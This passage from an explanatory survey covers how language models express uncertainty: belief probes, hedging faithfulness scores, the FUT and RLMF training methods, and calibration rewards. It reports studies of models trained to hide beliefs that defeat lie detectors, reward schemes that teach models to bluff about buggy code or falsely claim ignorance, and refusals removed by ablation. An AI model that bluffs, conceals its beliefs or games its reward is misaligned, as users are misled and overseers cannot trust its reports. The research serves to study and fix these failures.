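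The result for refusals was the opposite. Removing the finished model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model cut them only to 95%. So post-training can leave a model's representation of truth almost unchanged while changing what makes it decline to answer. Preference training could plausibly affect hedges in the same way, but Du and colleagues didn't look for a hedging direction.

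They looked for the source of the change in confidence that OpenAI's calibration charts showed. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, flatten or sharpen a model's output distribution, much as changing the sampling temperature does. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain the change.

Even this study can't isolate the effect of preference training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning came from a separate project, Tulu, so it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's finished model. The prompts also asked for TRUE or FALSE, so the direction may partly represent the word the model is about to write. A better test would measure the hedging direction, the answer margins and the probe's accuracy in one model after each training stage. Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF models used more strengtheners than hedges, unlike models from earlier training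 stages, but they studied only the text. There is good evidence of a gap between hidden states and wording, but its cause is still unknown.

### Whether a probe measures belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods for probing a model's beliefs and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to work, even if language models do have beliefs.

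A probe learns whatever separates the examples in its training data. If the true statements are also more plausible or more common in ordinary text, the probe may detect plausibility or frequency instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

Another problem is that researchers usually label answers by whether they are correct, not by whether the model believes them. If a model consistently misdates Newcomen's engine to 1698, a perfect correctness probe would reject that date even though the model believes it. When a correctness probe rejects a confident answer, it may be detecting knowledge that the model failed to express or signs that the answer is a typical mistake.

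*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining a model's "default belief" as what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and test whether probes can recover this belief when the model plays a character who contradicts it. But they discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so the test can't show whether a probe would detect a mistaken belief.

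Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. They warn against relying on any one of these conditions. There is good evidence that the *Inside-Out* probe is accurate, but none that the model uses what the probe reads. The hedging direction clearly affects the output, but it represents how an answer sounds rather than whether a claim is true. The truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues found comes closer to meeting the conditions, since it works across several subjects and can change the model's verdicts.

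None of this rules out beliefs in language models. In a post about their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the question is largely empirical, because a system may need to track the truth to achieve other goals. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the arguments that a model trained to predict words can't represent the world and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain its behaviour.

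Another reply is to look for beliefs without probes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model several related questions and credits it with a belief if the answers are consistent. Larger models pass this check more often. The method is closer to how people judge each other's beliefs, but it still depends on the model's answers, so a habit that affects every answer could go unnoticed.

The hardest test for a probe is a model trained to hide what it believes. Cooney (2026) built 13 such models for *Did you lie?* and checked their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Four lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but on the 13 trained models, the detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82,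 partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A probe result that contradicts a model's confident tone is a reason to sample more answers and ask related questions, but it doesn't prove that the model misreported its belief.

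## Training hedges to match the model's own confidence

A developer who wants honest hedges can sample many answers to a question, take their agreement as the model's confidence, and train the model to choose words that match, all without reading its hidden states. Researchers have done this with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, and both methods made hedges follow sampling agreement more closely. It is less clear whether the trained models draw on their own internal state or have learned which kinds of question usually need a hedge.

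### Scoring one answer and scoring a model

Both methods build on the faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024. The score is 1 minus the gap between an answer's decisiveness and the model's intrinsic confidence. Suppose a model dates Newcomen's engine to 1712 and seven of ten further samples agree, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.7. The table shows how four wordings would score, using illustrative estimates of decisiveness.

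| Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 1712." | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "It was very likely 1712." | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "It was likely 1712." | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| "It is unlikely that it was 1712." | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's true rate of agreement is 70%, the count will fall anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time.

The average of these scores over many questions can be high even for a model that never hedges. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average score equals its average confidence. If that is 80%, the model scores 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the scores in each bin, and gives every bin equal weight. If its answers span every level of confidence, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on cMFG.

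They tested five GPT and Gemini models on PopQA, which asks about people and works that are often obscure, and on Natural Questions, which collects real users' queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked the models to hedge where they were uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but how decisively the models answered was still only weakly linked to their confidence. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues reported that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7.

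The cMFG corrects for models that never hedge but not for models that always hedge in the same way. If a model calls every answer "possible", and readers take this to mean 50%, the gap between decisiveness and confidence averages 0.25 across the bins. The model scores 0.75, more than most leading models, although its wording doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from confident ones. A cMFG in this range therefore needs to be backed by a correlation between decisiveness and confidence, or at least by evidence that the hedges vary.

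The score also depends on how researchers estimate confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimators to the same written reasoning and got different patterns of faithfulness. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in a different sense in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They call wording faithful if the correct answer would not surprise the reader, so they compare the wording with the truth rather than with the model's confidence.

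### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

The cMFG assumes that a model's "perhaps" means what people mean by it. But a model could use the word in its own consistent way, which a user could learn to interpret. Liu and Cohan tested for such consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets from different fields. They told the models, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge or other marker of certainty per sentence. For each marker, they averaged the model's sampling-based confidence over all the sentences containing it, and they did the same for sentences with no marker.

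They then checked how well a marker's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. The table gives the average error on new questions from the same dataset and from other datasets. The last column shows how similar the order of the markers was across datasets, where 1 means the same order.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
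| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

A user who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence by about 26 points on another. The high rank correlations are also less reassuring because much of the agreement comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When sentences without hedges were excluded, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

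The markers also differed little from each other. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their average confidences was between 8% and 29% of the mean, depending on the model. At 20%, with a mean of 0.7, a typical marker would be within about 14 percentage points of the mean. This similarity can make low errors misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors in the table, but its markers were also among the least distinct, so the confidence behind its "possibly" and "certainly" may have been predictable because it was similar for both.

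For eight of the 13 models, a marker's average confidence correlated at 0.6 or higher with the model's accuracy on the dataset. The same marker accompanied more confidence on easy datasets than on hard ones. One would expect this if models placed hedges partly at random, since each marker's average confidence would then reflect the dataset's average.

Even a model with good information about its confidence might choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models samples from a simulated forecast and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Giving them the forecast's most likely value did not fix this. The score doesn't measure mismatched words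 alone, because part of it penalised models for leaving some phrases unused. Still, the result suggests that putting a probability into words is a separate skill from estimating it, and that developers could teach it separately.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, step by step

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which uses examples to teach a model to match its hedges to its confidence. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question. The method includes splitting each answer into its assertions, but they skipped this step because at least 98% of the short answers in their training data contained only one. They then estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradicted it, and chose a phrase from a fixed table based on how people interpret such words. The phrase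 is "certain" above 90% confidence, "likely" from 55% to 70%, and "impossible" at 10% or below.

Suppose the ten answers about Newcomen's engine give three different years.

| Sampled year | Times sampled | Agreement with the other nine | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1712 | 7 | 6/9 = 0.67 | likely |
| 1698 | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 1705 | 1 | 0/9 = 0 | impossible |

In one version of FUT, a second language model works the phrase into the answer, as in "It is likely that it was 1712." In the other, a template adds a sentence such as "It is likely." at the end. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers, without having to supply the correct date. Seven of the answers still give 1712, so a model that learns the examples perfectly will give each year as often as before.

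They trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on others. The table gives cMFG scores.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, phrase worked in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| FUT, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

These scores are far above those of the original models but close to the 0.75 that a model would score by calling every answer "possible". But the trained models did vary their hedges. With the phrase worked into the answer, the larger OLMo model described 54% of its answers as impossible or almost impossible, 7% as possible and 9% as very likely or certain. Its hedges still scored 0.76 when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely next token.

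Many of the low-confidence hedges would be strange in conversation. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," though the user had not mentioned Elsley. The sentence matches the model's low agreement, but a person would say "I don't know" or offer the name as a guess.

The researchers checked in two ways whether FUT had changed the wording without changing the answers. In one check, the larger OLMo model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points across three datasets. This measure counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer anywhere, so "It is impossible that it was 1712" would count as right if the answer was 1712.

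The second check was more direct. For each PopQA question, they sampled 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the trained one, grouped answers with the same meaning, and computed the total variation distance:

½ × Σ |group's share before − group's share after|.

If 1712 falls from 70% to 60% of answers and 1698 rises from 30% to 40%, the distance is 0.1. Two sets of 20 samples from an unchanged model also differ by chance, so the researchers measured the distance between such sets for comparison. The trained model's distances were only slightly larger. Adding the phrase at the end changed the answers less than asking the original model to hedge did.

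This check matters because training can also raise faithfulness by making a model give the same answer more often, as sharpening does. In FUT, most of the improvement must have come from the wording. The remaining errors were often unnecessary hedging. Where the version with the hedging phrase worked into the answer did worse than the original model, the model was mostly confident in its answer but hedged anyway.

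### Rewarding a model for predicting its own faithfulness

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its method, RLMF, trains a model to put a numerical confidence after each sentence. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the reward for each depends on how closely its confidence numbers match sampling agreement, and on its accuracy, calibration and format. Training reinforces responses whose reward exceeds the group's average.

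The new element is a prediction that the model makes about itself. After writing a response, it estimates how faithful its own confidence numbers are, from 0 to 1. The researchers compare this estimate with the share of sentences whose stated confidence falls within a set distance of the sampled confidence:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If a response's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, they multiply the difference by 1 + Z. If it is below average, they leave the difference unchanged.

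For example, a model writes four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Sampling gives 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.5. With an allowed distance of 0.1, the first three sentences are faithful, a share of 0.75. If the model predicted a share of 0.85, Z is 0.99, and a reward 0.2 above average becomes a learning signal of 0.398. If it made a very poor prediction of 0.15, Z is 0.64 and the signal is 0.328, which is less than a fifth lower.

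The model's self-ratings also help select the training data. Before training, the model rates how well its hedges fit its confidence on each candidate question, and the researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. After training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces the trained model's confidence numbers with hedges suited to the context.

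Liu and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on ten tasks, including school maths and the factual benchmark SimpleQA. They used a revised score, cMFG*, because the original can favour models whose confidence covers only part of the range. The two scores aren't directly comparable. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
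| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Both models trained with RLMF scored at least 0.80 on every task.

Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The 63% gain was for Qwen, where ordinary training did well on PopQA (0.75) but badly on several other tasks, scoring as low as 0.20. The gain for Llama was 9%.

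It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from self-knowledge, because RLMF also changes how much weight training gives to faithfulness. Ordinary training multiplies an above-average faithfulness reward by 1, while RLMF multiplies it by nearly 2 if the self-prediction is good. Comparing RLMF with a fixed multiplier of the same average size would isolate the effect of the predictions.

The models' self-predictions improved during training, but this too may have a simpler explanation. Once 80% of the confidence numbers in most of a model's responses are faithful, the model can predict 0.8 every time and get a Z close to 1. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment on this task is not the same as a model being broadly aware of its own thinking.

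Unlike FUT, RLMF also changed the answers. It rewarded accuracy, and Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%. A model trained this way can improve its score by reporting its consistency better or by changing how consistently it answers. On PopQA, though, the trained models' stated confidence matched how often their sampled answers agreed, both when agreement was low and when it was high, so they hadn't just become consistent about everything.

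### A hedge learned from the question

A model can learn to match its hedges to its average confidence on a topic rather than to its confidence in each answer. Suppose that when it is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers agree 95% of the time for capital cities and 25% of the time for the directors of minor films. It could score well on both topics by sounding certain about capitals and doubtful about directors. It would then hedge about the director of a minor film even if it gave the same name every time.

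Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe this problem for systems that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Such systems can exploit the subject of a question or its form, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The researchers propose subtracting what the question alone reveals:

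self-awareness ≈ performance with all information − performance with information about the question.

If a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80, and one limited to features of the question reaches 0.74, only the remaining 0.06 is evidence of self-awareness. This subtraction is approximate because the two kinds of information can overlap. Seo and colleagues found that existing prediction methods relied heavily on question shortcuts and generalised poorly.

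Other studies suggest that models have little information about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and those of Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, were right 78.2% of the time.

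Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. When two models differed in confidence, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. The researchers used a single yes-or-no answer, which may miss finer self-knowledge, and they cite contrary work by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers did.

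There is some sign that models' confidence reflects whether they know a particular fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence ratings to famous subjects than to obscure ones. For obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident about facts they had known beforehand, but prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation.

These studies mostly compare confidence with correctness, whereas FUT and RLMF use sampling agreement as the target. The shortcut can work for that target too. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that the variation in one model's answers tracks how hard a problem is for models in general, even among problems the model solves. A predictor that could judge difficulty from the question would therefore partly predict sampling agreement without access to the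 model.

### Which controls exist and which are missing

Testing on new kinds of question rules out the narrowest shortcuts, such as "hedge about film directors". The larger OLMo model, trained with FUT on PopQA, scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, though the researchers concede that these sets are not strictly a different domain. The evidence for RLMF is stronger. It carried over from PopQA to maths, and models trained only on maths word problems still averaged 0.80 and 0.81 over the ten tasks. A broader rule, such as "hedge about rare names and long problems", might still explain the RLMF results.

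Another control compares different answers to the same question, since the question can't explain why their hedges differ. In different samples from one FUT example, the trained OLMo model said Woody Allen was certainly, very likely or quite likely the director of *Anything Else*, but called another name almost impossible. This is evidence against the model choosing its hedges from the question alone. But it could still have judged by how familiar the name looked, and a few examples are not a systematic test.

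*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison systematically for probes. Early in a model's reasoning, its hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty across different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing only questions that other models had solved equally often. This reduced the advantage of its confidence estimates over the model's stated confidence from 0.08 to 0.05 in AUROC. Researchers could apply either control to trained hedges.

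The main experiments on both FUT and RLMF omit two more decisive tests. One is to change what the model knows. Researchers could choose 200 obscure films and teach a trained model the directors of 100 of them, using ordinary text without hedges. If sampling agreement rises and hedges disappear for those 100 films, but hedges remain for the other 100, the wording follows the model's knowledge. If the model keeps hedging about films it now knows, it has learned a rule about obscure films. The untaught films serve as a control, since training on text without hedges could reduce hedging everywhere.

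The other missing test is to train a second model on the questions and the first model's agreement scores, then have it predict those scores on new questions. If its predictions were as faithful as the first model's hedges, the hedges would provide no evidence of self-knowledge. Since a model trained with FUT can vary its hedge with its answer, a stricter version would also show the second model the answer.

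A model could plausibly pass these tests. Ji and colleagues found a direction in hidden states that controls how doubtful an answer sounds, so training might connect it to other signals of uncertainty. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that training has made this connection. The difference would matter most after an update. A model that hedges by type of question would keep hedging on answers it was no longer uncertain about, and it might sound sure about facts it could no longer recall.

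### Confident errors

A hedge that matches the model's own confidence can still mislead. If all ten samples wrongly date Newcomen's engine to 1698, FUT trains the model to write "It is certain that it was 1698." The original model would probably have given the year without comment. The added phrase might not increase reliance much, since people in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game trusted plain answers about as much as ones that claimed certainty. But the model would now be explicitly claiming certainty about a false date.

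*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* acknowledges that its method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. Such errors should be fairly rare on PopQA, because the trained OLMo model called fewer than 2% of its answers certain. The risk is greater with popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample. To lower the model's confidence in 1698, training would have to use the correct date.

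## Rewarding stated probabilities by whether the answer was right

A developer who has the correct answers can train a model to state probabilities that match how often it is right, but most training that uses correct answers doesn't attempt this. The standard way to train models to reason through maths and programming problems is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. No human judges the answer's tone, but this reward still encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know.

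### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at the date of Newcomen's engine has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

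Kalai, Nachum and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, which influence the models developers build and release. Of the ten popular benchmarks they list, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

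Some researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. When they tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a hedged guess as to a confident one. This reward favours guessing over abstaining without directly favouring a confident tone, but it does nothing to keep confidence in line with accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way and then asked how confident it was in its answers. Its accuracy was 63.0% and its ECE was 0.37, which is the ECE it would have if it said 100% every time. Before training, its average stated confidence was about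 93%, estimated by the earlier method of adding ECE and accuracy.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

Rewarding a claim that the checker can't verify turns the incentive to guess into an incentive to bluff. Tests can show that a program has a bug, but a program that passes them all may still have one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether Python functions were correct. The answer "correct" always earned b, while "buggy" earned r only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still earn b.

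If a fraction p of the model's attempts to reveal a bug succeed, honesty about a buggy function earns p × r on average. A simple comparison suggests that honesty should survive when pr is greater than b. One model had a p of 0.735 before this training, so r would have to be more than about 1.36 times b.

The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest is

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ.

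Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ represents the pull of the correct functions. Learning to say "correct" about those also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones:

κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

W_o and W_t measure how uncertain the model's verdicts are on the correct and the buggy functions, and c is the reward it loses by calling a correct function buggy. s measures how strongly training on correct functions affects verdicts on buggy ones, relative to training on buggy functions. If s = 1, c = b, and W_o = W_t, then κ = 1 and p̃r/b must exceed 2. As the model's verdicts on the correct functions settle, W_o approaches zero and only the simple comparison remains.

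Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on three tasks.

| Task | Claim paid without a check | Claim that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | The function is correct | It has a bug, with an input that reveals it |
| Logic problems in Datalog, a language of facts and rules | The conclusion follows | It doesn't follow, with a list of everything that does |
| School maths | "I don't know" | An answer, checked against the solution |

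In the maths task, the model fails by falsely claiming ignorance. The reward had the same form as in *Honesty over Accuracy*, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the predicted limit on λ is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but in two runs at about 9 it almost stopped answering. At a penalty of 9, a model should still answer questions it has a better than 90% chance of getting right. Training can therefore produce blanket abstention even though the reward favours selective abstention.

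Across all three tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time (or, in maths, nearly always claiming ignorance). Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered. The checker rewards only evidence that works, so the model gets better at producing it, and its success rate may rise enough for it to recover before bluffing takes over, which is the race in the paper's title. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. They compared nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold. With a real checker, five runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

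Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also causes errors. When pr/b was 3, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after training, down from 80% and 74%.

The paper proposes a schedule that starts with a large reward for verified claims and cuts it once the model's success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower reward. On the harder Datalog problems, an initial phase that rewarded only valid evidence raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the cut, in all three runs, the model still recognised at least 67% of the conclusions that didn't follow. With the lower reward from the start, this share fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

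They also trained a probe on the easier Datalog problems before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but most problems whose conclusions didn't follow now scored on the wrong side of its original cut-off. This resembles the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found, except that here the researchers knew which reward had produced it. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many results come from single runs.

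### Subtracting the squared error

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that a model gains by stating an accurate probability. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and earns

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure used to grade forecasts. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

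If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
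|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PPO-C's linear reward favoured ratings of 0 or 10, but with the squared term, stating an intermediate probability can earn the most. The model also earns more by choosing its most likely answer, because an answer with an accurately stated probability p earns p² on average. If 1712 has a 60% chance of being right and 1698 has a 30% chance, 1712 earns 0.36 on average and 1698 earns 0.09.

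This second incentive depends on also rewarding correctness. If the reward were only the squared-error penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and a stated probability of 60%, would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage such deliberately wrong answers.

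The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, for which stating the true probability gives the best expected score, but not all of them work here. The logarithmic score penalises a model that states probability q by −ln q when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. With this penalty in place of the squared error, an accurately stated 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would again earn more. No fixed bonus for correctness can prevent this for every p, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A bonus of 1 is enough for the squared error, which never exceeds 1.

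### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning and answer, then analysed what might be wrong before stating the probability that its answer was right.

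The table compares this with right-or-wrong training. In two versions, a separate classifier or a probe estimated the probability that the trained model's answer was right. The other datasets cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
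| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong, with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than the base model's, and the calibration reward made it much better. Stated probabilities were still off by about 21 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.21).

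Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

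The advantage over a separate classifier was less clear in maths. After training on 15,000 maths problems, both approaches had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the classifier better distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67).

### Letting the user set the threshold

A stated probability lets users decide how much risk to accept. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single model that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t set by the user. They first put t in the prompt and trained the model with a penalty for errors that matched t. But the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever t was, and it declined too many questions even when t was 0.

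They then had the model state a probability q for every answer and withheld the answer whenever q was below t. For each threshold, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. They averaged this reward over values of t from 0 to 1 to train for all thresholds at once. The model answers for thresholds up to q, which contributes q if it is right and −q if it is wrong. It abstains for the rest, which contributes q − q². The total is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on this reward therefore optimizes the model's average reward across users with every level of caution.

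Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
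| Qwen3-4B, trained | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

On BeyondAIME, the trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 solved far more problems. With t set to 0.5, the trained model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a version with ordinary right-or-wrong training.

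Wu and colleagues say the SimpleQA results prove that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The higher AUROC does show that some of the training carried over from maths to trivia. But the model's calibration error was 0.459 when only about 6% of its answers were right, so its average stated probability was probably around 50%. Stating 0% every time would have given an error of about 0.06.

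They also trained the model to state a probability for each step of a solution, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. This relates to Schulman's point that a single score for a long answer doesn't teach a model to show which part is doubtful. In one version, they multiplied the steps' probabilities to get a probability for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% then give 11%, so the model can express serious doubt about the solution without singling out any step. In the other version, they used the lowest probability of any step, so the model has to give at least one step a low probability to express serious doubt about the solution. With GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC was 0.617 for the original model, 0.741 with multiplication and 0.788 with the lowest probability.

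### Calibration without discrimination

The squared error can reveal when stated confidence is calibrated but uninformative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but says 90% for half of its answers and 30% for the rest, and is right at those rates. Its average squared error is lower, at 0.15, even though both models have an ECE of zero.

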